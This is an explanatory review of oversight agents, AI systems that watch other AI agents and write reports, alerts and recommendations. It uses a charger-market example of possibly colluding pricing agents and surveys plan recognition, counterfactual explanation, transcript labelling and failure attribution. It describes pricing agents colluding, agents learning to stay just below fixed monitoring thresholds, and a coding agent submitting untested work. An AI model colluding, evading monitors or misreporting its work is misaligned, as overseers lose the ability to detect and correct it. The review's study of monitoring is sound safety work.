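# Explanations and alerts from oversight agents that monitor other AI agents

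## What oversight agents are and what they report

An oversight agent is an AI system that watches other AI agents and reports on them. It reports to the people responsible for those agents, or to a coordinator, which is a program with authority to pause or restrict them. Organisations increasingly let AI agents carry out long runs of actions without asking anyone, and nobody can read everything these agents do. An oversight agent reads the record and produces a shorter report, which can be an explanation of what the agents are doing, an alert that something needs attention, or a proposal for what to do about it.

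The meaning of "oversight agent" varies. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term for AI systems that police a market in which other AI agents trade. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on the work of the research organisation Transluce, Schwettmann (2025) uses it for systems trained on large amounts of safety data. Some of these systems search for situations that make a model fail. In both uses, an AI system examines the behaviour of other AI systems because people cannot examine enough of it themselves.

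### Agents, groups and records

Most of these agents run on a large language model, a program trained on text that produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes such an agent as a model plus software that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and starts again. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more it acts directly in the world towards long-range goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to achieve them. A system that plans and books a holiday has much more agency than an image classifier, which has very little.

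A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in one environment and affect one another, even if they don't communicate directly. Reid and colleagues point out that two agents are linked if one reads a file the other wrote, and that two running copies of the same program count as two agents because each has its own context. The firms they consulted in mid-2026 seldom connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that start several worker agents on parts of one job, though the assistants of different employees could already interact through shared documents and calendars.

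Oversight agents work from transcripts, the stored records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. A transcript sometimes includes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. This text is useful to an overseer because a plan may appear there before any action does. Reid and colleagues consider the chain of thought the best tool now available for detecting deception, but they warn that training a model to be more capable can make its reasoning harder for people to read. For a group of agents, the full record includes every agent's transcript and the messages between them, and often nobody has collected these in one place.

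### Reports, alerts and recommendations

Suppose five shops each use an AI agent to sell the same phone charger in one online market. Every few minutes, each agent reads its rivals' prices and resets its own. The company that runs the market has an oversight agent, which can read all five agents' transcripts and the public list of prices. On Tuesday, seller A raises its price from 10 dollars to 12. The other four follow within the hour, and none of the five lowers its price afterward. On Thursday, the same thing happens at 14 dollars.

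The oversight agent might first write a strategy report, which explains in ordinary language what a monitored agent is trying to do, how, and what the evidence is. In this case, it could report that sellers B to E match every price rise by A and never undercut it. As evidence, it could cite two rises in three days, each matched within an hour, and B's reasoning in its chain of thought that undercutting A only starts a price war. It could also note that the five sellers exchanged no messages, and that a rise in the wholesale price of chargers would produce much the same pattern. Such a report helps someone at the market company interpret the behaviour and decide what to check next, which here is the wholesale price.

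An alert is a cruder signal that the oversight agent sends when a score passes a threshold. The score could be how closely the five sellers' prices move together. The alert helps a person decide whether to stop other work and look at these sellers now, and it doesn't need to explain anything.

A policy recommendation proposes an action or a rule for the agents. For example, it might recommend that the market bar all five agents from raising prices for a day while staff ask the shops for their supply invoices. It helps people decide whether to intervene and how strongly.

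These outputs can go wrong independently. An alert may be justified while the attached strategy report gives the wrong reason, and an accurate report may come with a recommendation that penalises five honest shops for their supplier's price rise. A good score on one output is therefore weak evidence about the others.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes a similar division from the perspective of the supervisor, whose attention it treats as the scarce resource. Someone must decide which agents deserve scrutiny and which behaviour warrants intervention. Alerts help with the first decision and recommendations with the second. The paper also calls for summaries of what agents are doing over time, as opposed to explanations of single decisions, and a strategy report is one such summary. Every interruption causes delay and takes up attention, which the paper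 weighs against the risk of letting an agent go on to make an irreversible error.

The recipient of an oversight agent's report may not be a person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes an "oversight layer" made up of a monitor that detects when an agent needs outside intervention and an interface through which somebody intervenes, perhaps by rejecting an action or supplying a missing fact about the task. A trusted automated system could take the human's place at that interface, especially where the monitor flags many actions. A score and a permitted response would be more useful to such a system than a paragraph about the sellers' motives.

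The word "policy" has two meanings in this field. In machine learning, a policy is an agent's own rule for choosing actions. *The Oversight Game* (2025), for example, describes an "AI policy" that chooses between going ahead and asking a human, and a "human policy" that chooses between trusting the AI and overseeing it. In government and management, a policy is a rule that someone imposes on a group. Seller B's habit of matching A is a policy in the machine-learning sense, and a one-day ban on price rises is a policy in the managerial sense. A strategy report tries to reconstruct the agents' own rules from outside, whereas a policy recommendation proposes a rule to impose on them. Tomašev and colleagues use both meanings in *Virtual Agent Economies*, writing about learning methods that produce fair agent policies and also about market-shaping policies that a government might adopt.

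### Why people need the help

Agents work at machine speed, so an error can spread through a group of them before anyone opens a transcript. Reid and colleagues expect procedures that rely on human-paced escalation to become overloaded. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents may start subagents to handle parts of a task, which multiplies the activity to monitor. It also questions some of the usual remedies. For example, a rollback requires a safe earlier state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none.

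*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that hiring more reviewers would help only a limited amount and would weaken the reason for using agents, which is that they work without supervision. It then considers AI monitors that can match the scale and speed of the agents they watch, an approach it calls promising but potentially perilous. The monitors can have the same faults as any other AI agent, and if their presence leads people to rely more heavily on agents, a failure of the monitors will do wider damage.

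Reading the transcripts faster would still not catch the five sellers, because each transcript, taken alone, shows an agent that looks at public prices and picks a profitable one. Chan and colleagues use collusion as an example of behavior that requires a group. They also note that one agent moving money rapidly between accounts may be harmless, while a vast number doing so at once could bring down a server or a stock market.

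Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate plain-text request that omits the departure city and class of travel. A booking agent makes the usually correct assumption that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Neither agent's record contains an obvious blunder. To see that the fault lies in the details lost between the agents, a reader needs both records and the contractor's circumstances. Reid and colleagues also warn that some group failures have no decisive step, because the harm builds up from many individually reasonable actions.

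This is a strong argument for reading across transcripts but a weaker one for using a language model to do it, since an ordinary statistics program can detect that five prices move together. A language model becomes useful when the evidence is in the agents' messages and written reasoning, or when a person needs an explanation of the pattern and not just a number. One example is Docent, a tool that Schwettmann presents. A user loosely describes a behaviour, such as flattery, and Docent turns the description into a detailed procedure for deciding whether a transcript contains that behaviour. Human experts can correct the procedure, which can then run over large volumes of transcripts.

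### Watching live and reviewing afterwards

An oversight agent can monitor other agents as they act or read the stored record later. Only real-time monitoring can stop an action before it takes effect. Chan and colleagues explain that it requires an immediate decision, so it suits violations of clear rules, such as use of a forbidden tool, leakage of sensitive information, or activity above a cap. It can also flag obvious anomalies. Real-time monitoring need not store anything. For example, a filter in a messaging service can delete a harmful message without keeping a log of the chat, which matters to business customers with confidential information.

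Later review requires logs and gives analysts time to trace an incident to its source or find harm that emerges only over months, such as bias in an agent that hires staff. Chan and colleagues observe that logs may have to be kept for this purpose after the agent is gone, since a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory and carry on. If an analyst discovers a form of misbehaviour in the logs, live monitors can flag it the next time.

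In the charger market, a live monitor could freeze prices on Tuesday afternoon based only on four matched prices. A review at the end of the month would have thirty days of prices and the wholesale invoices. But if the sellers were colluding, customers would have overpaid for most of the month by then.

### Three designs, so far untested

*Visibility into AI Agents* was published in 2024, when, by its own account, agents sometimes struggled with simple tasks. It proposes monitoring groups of agents by attaching identifiers to what they send out, so that a monitor can work out which agents took part in the same interactions. The monitor then computes indicators of their joint activity and raises a flag when one passes a threshold. For collusion, Chan and colleagues suggest correlation in price movements, the score used in the charger example. They would also flag an agent that gains unusual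 influence, through very large transactions or many subagents, and pause the activity until someone verifies that the user approved it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. Deployers, the companies that run agents for users, would do most of this work because they can already see what goes in and out. Chan and colleagues do not press for immediate adoption. They worry mainly about privacy, since a detailed log of what someone's agent does is close to a log of that person's life.

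*Virtual Agent Economies* gives automated overseers a larger part. Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers for a market of AI agents:

- AI overseers monitor activity in real time, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or risk to the whole market.
- Automated adjudication systems take up the flagged cases. They can place a temporary hold on an account or a transaction while they gather data.
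- Human experts review only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases.

All of this depends on tamper-proof records of what the agents did. The paper's closing recommendations reduce the scheme to two tiers, AI overseers and human reviewers, with automatic containment as soon as an overseer detects something. This leaves out the separate adjudication system, which could examine a flag before it freezes an honest seller's account. According to the paper, oversight agents will be critical in either version but cannot be effective without a broader governance framework.

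Later that year, most of the same group published *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the hypothesis that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a network of less capable agents with complementary skills. The paper proposes four layers of defence: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and outside regulation. In the monitoring layer, software tracks risk indicators in real time, including concentrations of power and possible routes for collusion. It also looks for clusters of agents that may be forming a single capable system. Independent, certified human overseers have authority to investigate and intervene, and forensic tools help them reconstruct what caused an incident.

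Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold. For example, the five sellers might space out their price rises until the correlation looked innocent. They propose varying the triggers and hiding them from the agents, as financial auditors do. That seems sensible against a colluder, but it also prevents an honest shop from finding out which rule its agent broke.

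These designs depend heavily on two assumptions. The first, which *Distributional AGI Safety* states openly, is that the layers fail for different reasons. An overseer built on the same language model as the agents it watches could easily violate this assumption, and Reid and colleagues list such shared blind spots among the risks of multi-agent systems. The second assumption is that someone can observe the whole group of agents. A market operator can, but Reid and colleagues note that on the open internet no platform sits between the participants, so by default no one is in a position to see them all.

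All three papers present their schemes as designs, and none tests its scheme on a working population of agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* calls a purely theoretical approach insufficient and recommends supervised pilots on bounded problems, such as a university campus's energy grid. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that many of its measures are not yet fully developed in practice. In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which followed a workshop with the Brookings Institution, still listed continuous monitoring and automated containment among the things to establish.

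A proper test of the alerts would have to count right and wrong flags. In a market with thousands of groups of sellers, a few of which fix prices, the true-positive rate is the share of price-fixing groups that the oversight agent flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest groups that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged groups that are fixing prices, so it measures how often an alert is worth a reviewer's time. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all groups that fix prices. When misbehaviour is rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

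## Working out another agent's strategy and putting it into words

An alert needs only a score, but a strategy report has to describe what the monitored agents are trying to do, which transcripts rarely state outright. Seller B's record in the charger market contains prices, times and a few lines of reasoning. An observer has to infer from these that B matches every rise by A, and then work out why. Methods for doing this differ mainly in what the observer needs besides the record. Some need a list of the agents' possible plans, others need a simulator that can replay events with something changed, and the least demanding needs only a language model.

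### Overhearing a team with a known plan

Plan recognition infers agents' plans from their actions. In *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) used it to monitor a team of 11 to 20 programs that simulated the evacuation of civilians by helicopter. Four research groups had written the programs separately, and the programs ran on computers in different parts of the country. During trial runs, operators in different states sometimes made frantic phone calls to one another to find out whether the system was working.

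Kaminka and colleagues built a monitor called Overseer that reads only the messages a team of agents routinely sends, so nobody has to modify the agents. Making every agent report its state would have required many more messages. For a team of eleven, regular reports would have meant about 50,000 messages in a 15-minute run, and reports of changes alone about 2,000. The team ordinarily sent about 100, which gave Overseer little evidence, since that is about one message for every twenty changes of state.

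Overseer makes up for this with two charts that the team's operator already has. One breaks the mission into about 40 plans and shows which can follow which. The other divides the team into subteams, such as transport and escort, and links each to the plans it carries out. Overseer also uses the average duration of each plan and the points at which the team usually communicates. It can learn both from earlier runs.

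A typical message announces that the sender has started or finished a named plan. Overseer treats the message as true, but the name may fit several points in the mission. For example, the helicopters land troops once to pick people up and again to drop them off. When a message announces the start of a plan, Overseer considers each place X in the chart that fits it, and each plan W that could have come just before:

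new belief in X ∝ sum over all W of (belief that W has just ended) × (chance that X follows W) × (chance that the agent announces this step)

It then scales the results so that they add to one. Suppose Overseer gives a probability of 0.6 that the outward flight has just ended and 0.2 that the return flight has, and the other two factors are equal. After a message about landing troops, the pick-up then has a probability of 0.75 and the drop-off 0.25.

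Overseer also updates its beliefs when it hears no message. In each time step without one, it sets the probability that a running plan ends to 1 − e^(−1/d), where d is the plan's average duration in steps. For a plan that lasts sixty steps on average, this is about 1.7 percent per step, however long the plan has already run. Overseer therefore moves some of its belief to the plans that could come next. It moves less to a plan if agents usually announce the switch to it, because an announcement would probably have come by now.

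Kaminka and colleagues first applied this procedure to each agent separately, and it failed. They compared Overseer's most likely guess with the team's actual state at 22 to 45 points in each of ten runs. On average, fewer than 4 percent of the guesses were right. Most agents rarely sent a message, and the average durations were a poor guide to when a silent agent had moved on to its next step. A flight could take 15 seconds or almost two minutes, depending on the route.

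The remedy was to assume that teammates agree on their joint plan. If one member of the transport team announces that transport has begun, Overseer infers that the rest of that team has begun too. It also infers that the escort team has started escorting, because the two teams share a larger plan for the landing zone. This assumption alone raised accuracy by 15 to 30 points, even when Overseer guessed randomly among the remaining possibilities. Knowing the team's communication habits raised it further. For example, whichever helicopter reaches the civilians first will tell the others, so Overseer can rule out every later stage of the mission until that message arrives. With all the techniques, accuracy averaged 84 percent and ranged from 72 to 97 percent.

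The habits came from successful runs and were less reliable in two runs where more agents crashed or stopped responding. Missing messages had a smaller effect. When the researchers hid a random tenth of the messages from Overseer in three of the runs, accuracy fell by less than 8 percent in two and by slightly more than 10 percent in the third.

Kaminka and colleagues also gave the messages from those three runs to five novices, along with the charts and average durations. The novices were right about 60 percent of the time. Overseer did better than the only human expert in two runs and worse in the third. That expert was the paper's first author, so this is a rough comparison.

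The assumption of agreement also makes the computation manageable. If each of eleven agents could be carrying out any of forty plans, there would be 40^11 combinations, or about 4 × 10^17. The number in which they all agree grows only in proportion to the number of plans. But Overseer's fastest version cannot represent a team member that has abandoned the joint plan, which is often what an oversight agent most needs to find. Kaminka and colleagues add checks that catch many, but not all, of these disagreements.

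Overseer names a plan on the chart and gives its probability. It can therefore recognise only strategies that somebody wrote down beforehand, and it depends on truthful messages. It is reasonable to assume both a chart and truthful messages when the team's own operator runs the monitor, but not in the charger market, where nobody has a chart of the sellers' plans and a colluding seller would have a reason to mislead.

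### Asking what would have happened

Explaining agents without a published plan requires a different kind of evidence. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a method in which a language model tests possible causes in a simulator before it writes an explanation. Gyevnár and colleagues tried it on simulated traffic, where each vehicle is an agent.

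The method draws on a psychological theory of how people choose among causes. According to this theory, people imagine similar situations and favour the factor that goes along with the event across them. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people usually blame the drink. A sober driver on the same road would not have crashed, while a drunk one would probably have crashed even without that tree. AXIS replaces the imagined situations with simulated ones:

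1. A user asks why a vehicle did something. AXIS turns the record into text that lists positions, speeds and named manoeuvres such as "change left" or "stop".
2. The language model chooses a query. A "what" query looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time. A "what if" query makes a vehicle carry out a chosen manoeuvre. Two further queries remove a vehicle from the scene or add one.
3. The simulator runs the changed scene and returns what the vehicles did, together with scores for the vehicle in question on such things as acceleration and collisions.
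4. The model drafts an explanation from the result, then chooses another query or stops. After ten rounds at most, it writes a final explanation from everything it has gathered.

In the lane-change example, the user asks why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane. Vehicle 1 had cut in front of it and was slowing for a right turn. One "what" query shows that vehicle 1 was moving right, into vehicle 0's lane, at the time. A "what if" query keeps vehicle 0 in its lane, and the model concludes that staying would have been less safe and less efficient. When vehicle 1 is removed, vehicle 0 never changes lanes. The final explanation is that vehicle 0 moved left because vehicle 1 had blocked its path and slowed it down.

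A "what" query showed that the third vehicle, vehicle 2, was yielding, and the model concluded that vehicle 2 had no influence. This inference is weaker than the one about vehicle 1, because a yielding vehicle can still affect its neighbours. Removing vehicle 2 would have tested its influence directly.

For comparison, Gyevnár and colleagues gave the same models the record without the simulator. GPT-4.1 answered that vehicle 1 had moved right and pulled ahead, "creating space", and that vehicle 0 took the opportunity to improve its driving conditions. This gets the cause backwards, because vehicle 1 was an obstacle, but it names the right vehicle and manoeuvre and sounds sensible because drivers often change lanes for that reason. With the simulator, GPT-4.1 explained that vehicle 0 moved to avoid a conflict with vehicle 1. In an earlier version of the paper under the same title, Gyevnár,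 Lucas and colleagues (2025) also quote an explanation from DeepSeek-R1 that cites two tests. Vehicle 0 stayed in its lane both when the simulator prevented vehicle 1's manoeuvre and when it removed vehicle 1.

The full evaluation used ten scenarios with up to five vehicles each, and up to three questions per scenario. Five scenarios contained only normal driving, two included a vehicle that behaved irrationally, and three included vehicles hidden from view. Five language models wrote explanations. One was an OpenAI reasoning model, identified as o1 in the paper's text and as o4-mini in its results.

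A sixth model, Claude 3.5, rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 against one the researchers had written. It also used the explanation to try to pick the vehicle's goal and its next action from four options each. The table gives the scores without the simulator first and with AXIS second.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Perceived correctness (1 to 5) | Goals predicted correctly | Next actions predicted correctly |
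|---|---|---|---|
| None (no explanation given) | – | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |

Perceived correctness rose by 0.23 to 0.64 points for every model. Goal prediction improved for four models, by at least 23 percent of the starting score, but next-action prediction improved for only two.

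The correctness scores rose consistently, which is encouraging, but the individual gains are small. The standard errors on those scores are mostly around 0.3, about the size of the smaller gains. The prediction scores are all consistent with a set of 22 questions. If there were 22, GPT-4.1 improved by three correct answers.

The way Gyevnár and colleagues selected explanations also favours AXIS. AXIS drafted an explanation in each round, and for each question they reported the draft that the evaluator had rated highest on correctness and preference combined. The baseline had no series of drafts to choose from. A real user would receive the final explanation with no way to know which draft was best, and later drafts can be worse. In the seventh round, average scores dropped because Llama tested a vehicle unrelated to its earlier queries and based its explanation only on that result.

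Because the judge was a language model, it is still unclear whether people would understand these explanations, predict better with them or notice when one is wrong. Claude 3.5 seems to have judged differently from a human reader. It often marked explanations down for lacking exact times and distances, which people may find superfluous. It also predicted less accurately after reading the reasoning models' longer explanations. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the extra causes confused it, and they call for a study with human subjects.

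For oversight, the more worrying results come from the scenarios where AXIS struggled. The models mostly ignored irrational driving. They seemed to assume that every driver follows the rules, so they never had the simulator make one break them. With hidden vehicles, they either missed the hidden cause or treated every other vehicle as hidden, even though their instructions warned that hidden vehicles might be present. An oversight agent that made the same errors would explain misbehaving agents as if they were behaving normally. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better, but a simulator can only test causes that the model proposes.

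AXIS also needs a simulator that reproduces how the other agents would react. For traffic, Gyevnár and colleagues could use existing planning software. For the charger market, someone would have to run copies of the five sellers' agents with their original instructions, and the market company may not have access to those.

### Agents that partly compete

The vehicles in AXIS got in one another's way but did not have to choose allies. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, so a player's strategy includes choosing friends and enemies. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov et al., 2025) presents three kinds of explanation for such games. Each requires a simulator and every player's policy (in the machine-learning sense), which the observer must either have or assume.

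One kind of explanation describes how an action is likely to affect each player. The observer fixes the action, simulates the next turn many times while the other players follow their usual policies, and records how well each player is doing at the end. The explanation consists of each player's average result. If an action raises Turkey's prospects and lowers Italy's, the others are likely to read it as friendly to Turkey and hostile to Italy, even if the players haven't communicated.

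Another kind lists what the other players will probably do in response, which is simply each player's most common action in the same simulations.

The last kind describes relationships. The observer simulates the game many times without fixing any action, then calculates the correlation between each pair of players' results. A value near +1 means two players tend to do well or badly together, and a value near −1 means one gains when the other loses. Values near zero are hard to interpret because they can come from indifference or from a complicated relationship. Orner and colleagues interpret the correlation as friendliness only where one player's actions can affect the other's result. This restriction matters in the charger market, where the profits of five honest sellers with the same supplier would also rise and fall together.

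Orner and colleagues tested the methods mainly on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe before the First World War. They used the version without messages, in which players can signal only through their moves. In one example, Austria attacks Venice and helps Turkey keep Italy out of Constantinople. The correlations show that Austria and Italy are opponents, and the average results show that the move hurts Italy and helps Turkey.

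Orner and colleagues checked the correlations against the judgment of two human players, who looked at 30 boards, each from the position of one power, and named that power's top friends and enemies. The researchers scored each ranking by how close to the top it placed these names, with 1 as a perfect score. Rankings based on the correlations scored 0.66 to 0.81, while random rankings scored 0.55 to 0.58. The two players' own rankings scored about 0.72 to 0.86 against each other.

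The first user study recruited 26 people who knew the rules of Diplomacy and kept 23 after checks on knowledge and consistency. Each participant saw three boards, each with a stronger and a weaker strategy, and answered the same questions before and after reading an explanation. When the explanation combined all three kinds, participants became more willing to choose the stronger strategy in 65 percent of cases and never became less willing. They rated their understanding of the effect on friends and enemies higher in 41 percent of cases. With the list of probable actions alone, they did so in 23 percent of cases, and the change was not statistically significant.

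The second study used a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain by betraying another but all lose if everyone does. Three language-model agents try to avoid punishment for a robbery. They exchange private messages, and then each declares the other two innocent or guilty. Orner and colleagues gave the agents personalities: a deceitful con artist, a trusting "simple person" and a selfish but fairly honest politician. They recruited 38 graduate-level computer science students and kept 33, after dropping those who said they did not understand the explanations. Each student read one to three conversations and compared two messages a player might send next.

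After reading the explanation, students moved towards the message with the better expected result in 73 percent of cases and away from it in 5 percent. Their judgement of which other player was friendlier and more trustworthy moved in the predicted direction in 59 percent of cases. They rated their own understanding of the messages' effects higher in 30 percent of cases.

These results show that people use the explanations, but they are weaker evidence that the explanations are true. In both studies, the explanations favoured the option the researchers counted as better, so a participant who did as the explanation suggested would have scored well. No group received a wrong explanation, so the studies don't show whether people can tell a wrong explanation from a right one. When Orner and colleagues ran a similar exercise with language-model agents, the agents also followed the explanations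 in most cases, so a coordinator built on a language model might be no less likely than a person to follow them.

Orner and colleagues left the list of probable actions out of the second study, partly because it can mislead when the players are language models. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness. The researchers turned this off to get one typical reply, but some of the resulting outcomes were improbable when they turned it back on. An observer who replays a language-model agent once with the randomness off may therefore describe something the agent would seldom do.

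All three methods describe the effects of an action, which may not be the agent's reasons for choosing it. When Austria makes a move that helps Turkey, the help may be an offer of alliance or just a side effect of attacking Italy. The simulations show that the move helps Turkey, but not whether Austria intended it to.

### Summarising the transcript

The simplest method is to give a language model the transcript and ask what the agent was trying to do. This needs no chart of plans or simulator, and it works on any record that fits in the model's input. It is also the most natural choice for agents that write their messages and reasoning in ordinary language.

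*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a more disciplined version called Act-ONOMY. It uses a fixed vocabulary of 10 actions, such as planning, retrieving and evaluating, divided into 46 subactions and 120 finer categories. The researchers derived these from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in published papers. A language model splits a transcript into turns, picks out the phrases that indicate a behaviour and labels each one, so every label is tied to a quotation. It consults a library of difficult cases that people have already decided. It then counts the labels, divides the transcript into phases and writes a short summary of each phase.

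Gao and colleagues applied this to SWE-agent, a system that repairs software, and compared a successful run with a failed one. In the successful run, the agent found the fault, fixed it, checked the fix and submitted it in 10 turns. The failed run took 16 turns and included two dead ends. Near the end, the agent wrote that it would be prudent to test the changes, noted that it could not run the necessary server, and submitted the work anyway. A reader who saw only the final result would miss this, but can easily verify it from the quotations.

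It is harder to say whether this habit explains the failure. In a larger sample of 32 runs, the agent recognised the limits of its knowledge and then submitted its work in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. Chance could easily produce this difference. The agent may also have submitted unchecked work because the task was already going badly.

The labels are fairly reproducible. On 20 sentences from held-out papers, agreement between the language model and a human coder was 0.74 for the broad actions and 0.71 for the subactions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two human coders was 0.87 and 0.72. Gao and colleagues consider the broad profiles usable in the settings they sampled, but say that fine-grained interpretation and diagnosis need further validation. Their samples include 100 transcripts from each of two multi-agent systems, but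 for these they compare how often each kind of action occurs overall, which reveals little about how the agents influenced one another.

A quotation proves that the agent wrote certain words, but not that the thought behind them caused the action. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation names the causes that produced the behaviour. A summary can report every event correctly and still be unfaithful if it is wrong about what caused them.

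Unfaithful summaries are easy to produce because most records fit several explanations. A model trained on a lot of text about driving can give the usual reason for a lane change whether or not it applies. GPT-4.1's account of vehicle 0 fits this pattern. An agent's written chain of thought narrows the possible explanations, but if it leaves out the real reason for an action, an accurate summary of it will too.

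Readers can't reliably tell from the prose whether an explanation is faithful, because an unfaithful one may be just as clear and detailed. Gyevnár and colleagues note that people's judgements of explanations depend heavily on fluency, and language models write very fluently. In their tests, the explanations written without a simulator received middling marks for correctness, but with those from four of the five models, the evaluator predicted goals slightly less accurately than with no explanation.

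### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

One way to test an explanation is to have a person or a second model read it and predict what the agent will do next, preferably in a situation that the explanation doesn't describe. The tester compares these predictions with the agent's actual behaviour and with predictions made without the explanation. The second comparison is essential because it shows whether the explanation helped. With DeepSeek-R1's AXIS explanations, the evaluator picked the correct goal from four options half the time, compared with 56 percent of the time without an explanation.

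The prediction test exposes vague explanations. "Seller B is responding to market conditions" could be true of any seller and doesn't help anyone guess B's next price, whereas "B will match A's next rise within an hour" can be proved wrong. But an explanation can predict well and still name the wrong cause. If all five sellers are following the wholesale price of chargers, and A happens to react first, "B copies A" will predict B's prices very well even though it is false.

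The removal test addresses this by taking away the stated cause and checking whether the behaviour changes. In practice, the tester restores the situation just before the action, changes one thing and lets the agents continue. For an agent that acts with some randomness, a single replay is not enough, as the improbable outcomes in Orner and colleagues' game suggest. The tester should run the situation many times with the cause and many times without it, and compare the rates:

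effect of the cause = (share of runs with the behaviour when the cause is present) − (share of runs with the behaviour when it is absent)

Suppose the market company can rerun B's agent from Tuesday morning. With A's price rise in the record, B raises its price in 18 of 20 runs. With A's price held at 10 dollars and everything else unchanged, B raises its price in 3 of 20. The effect is 0.75, which supports the claim that B follows A. If B had still raised its price in 17 of the 20 runs with A's price held, the effect would be only 0.05, and the analyst should look at the wholesale price instead. A second set of runs could keep A's rise and hold the wholesale price flat.

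The test can miss a real cause when either of two causes would be enough on its own. If A's rise and a higher wholesale price would each make B raise its price, removing just one changes nothing and both look irrelevant, so the tester has to remove them together. A replay can also create a situation that never occurs in practice, such as a market where costs double and nobody reacts. The agent's behaviour there may reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere.

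In a group, the result also depends on how much the tester removes. Taking A out of the market would show whether A's presence matters, but C might then become the seller that the others follow. Keeping A in the market but holding its price flat tests one particular act. The two tests that DeepSeek-R1 cited for the lane change differ in the same way. This distinction matters for failure attribution, the task of naming the agent and the step that caused a group to fail, because an agent can be necessary to a failure without having made the decisive mistake.

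AXIS uses removal to find causes, but Gyevnár and colleagues did not use it to score the finished explanations. Such a score would require new runs that the model had not already seen. Orner and colleagues also use their simulations to produce explanations, and their user studies measure how people respond to the explanations. Neither study therefore directly measures how often removing the stated cause also removes the behaviour.

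## Tracing a group's failure to one agent and one step

When a group of agents fails at its task, whoever repairs it needs to know which agent and which step were at fault. Finding them is called failure attribution, and it is difficult because errors spread. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes how one invented fact or misdirected message can pass through several rounds of interaction and set off further failures that hide the original cause.

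### A six-step example

Suppose the company that runs the charger market has three agents of its own. It asks them whether the wholesale price of chargers rose in the week when the five sellers raised their prices. The correct answer is that it rose from 6 dollars to 7.20. The group's transcript, or log, has six steps:

1. The Planner asks the Researcher for Monday's and Friday's wholesale prices.
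2. The Researcher looks up a discontinued model of the charger and replies that it cost 6 dollars on both days.
3. The Planner passes these figures to the Checker and asks it to compare them with the sellers' invoices.
4. The Checker reports an error: Friday's invoices show 7.20 dollars.
5. The Planner replies that the invoices probably include delivery, and tells the Checker to use 6 dollars.
6. The Checker submits the answer that the wholesale price did not rise.

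The Researcher made the mistake at step 2, in a message that looked normal. The first sign of trouble is the Checker's message at step 4, so a hasty reader might suspect the Checker, even though it was right.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents a multi-agent log as a sequence h1, h2, ..., hn, where each h is one agent's output. Given a log that ends in failure, the task is to name the earliest step whose error caused the failure. The agent that took this step is the responsible agent.

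The word "caused" needs a definition, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, provide one. Take a step t that contains a mistake, replace the action with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone and let the later steps adjust. If the group now succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error. The answer is the first of these:

decisive step = the smallest t such that the action at t is a mistake, and correcting it turns failure into success

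In the example, correcting h2 would be enough. Correcting h5 would also be enough if the Planner had sent the Researcher back to check. Both errors are decisive, and the rule selects h2 because it came first.

Researchers score methods on agent accuracy, the share of logs for which a method names the right agent, and step accuracy, the share for which it names the right step. Agent accuracy can be much higher than step accuracy because an agent usually takes many steps. If the Researcher took 20 of the 50 steps in a log, naming it would still leave 20 candidate steps. Failures may also cluster in one agent, so a method could achieve fairly high agent accuracy by always naming that agent, without analyzing the logs.

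### Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains logs of 184 failed attempts by teams of agents to answer difficult questions, most of which require web searches or work with files. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the logs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

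Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named one responsible agent, one decisive step and the reason. They marked the 15 to 30 percent of judgements they were unsure of, discussed them until everyone agreed, and then checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log. The definition depends on what would happen after a correction. The experts assessed this by reading and discussing the logs, so the labels are informed judgements.

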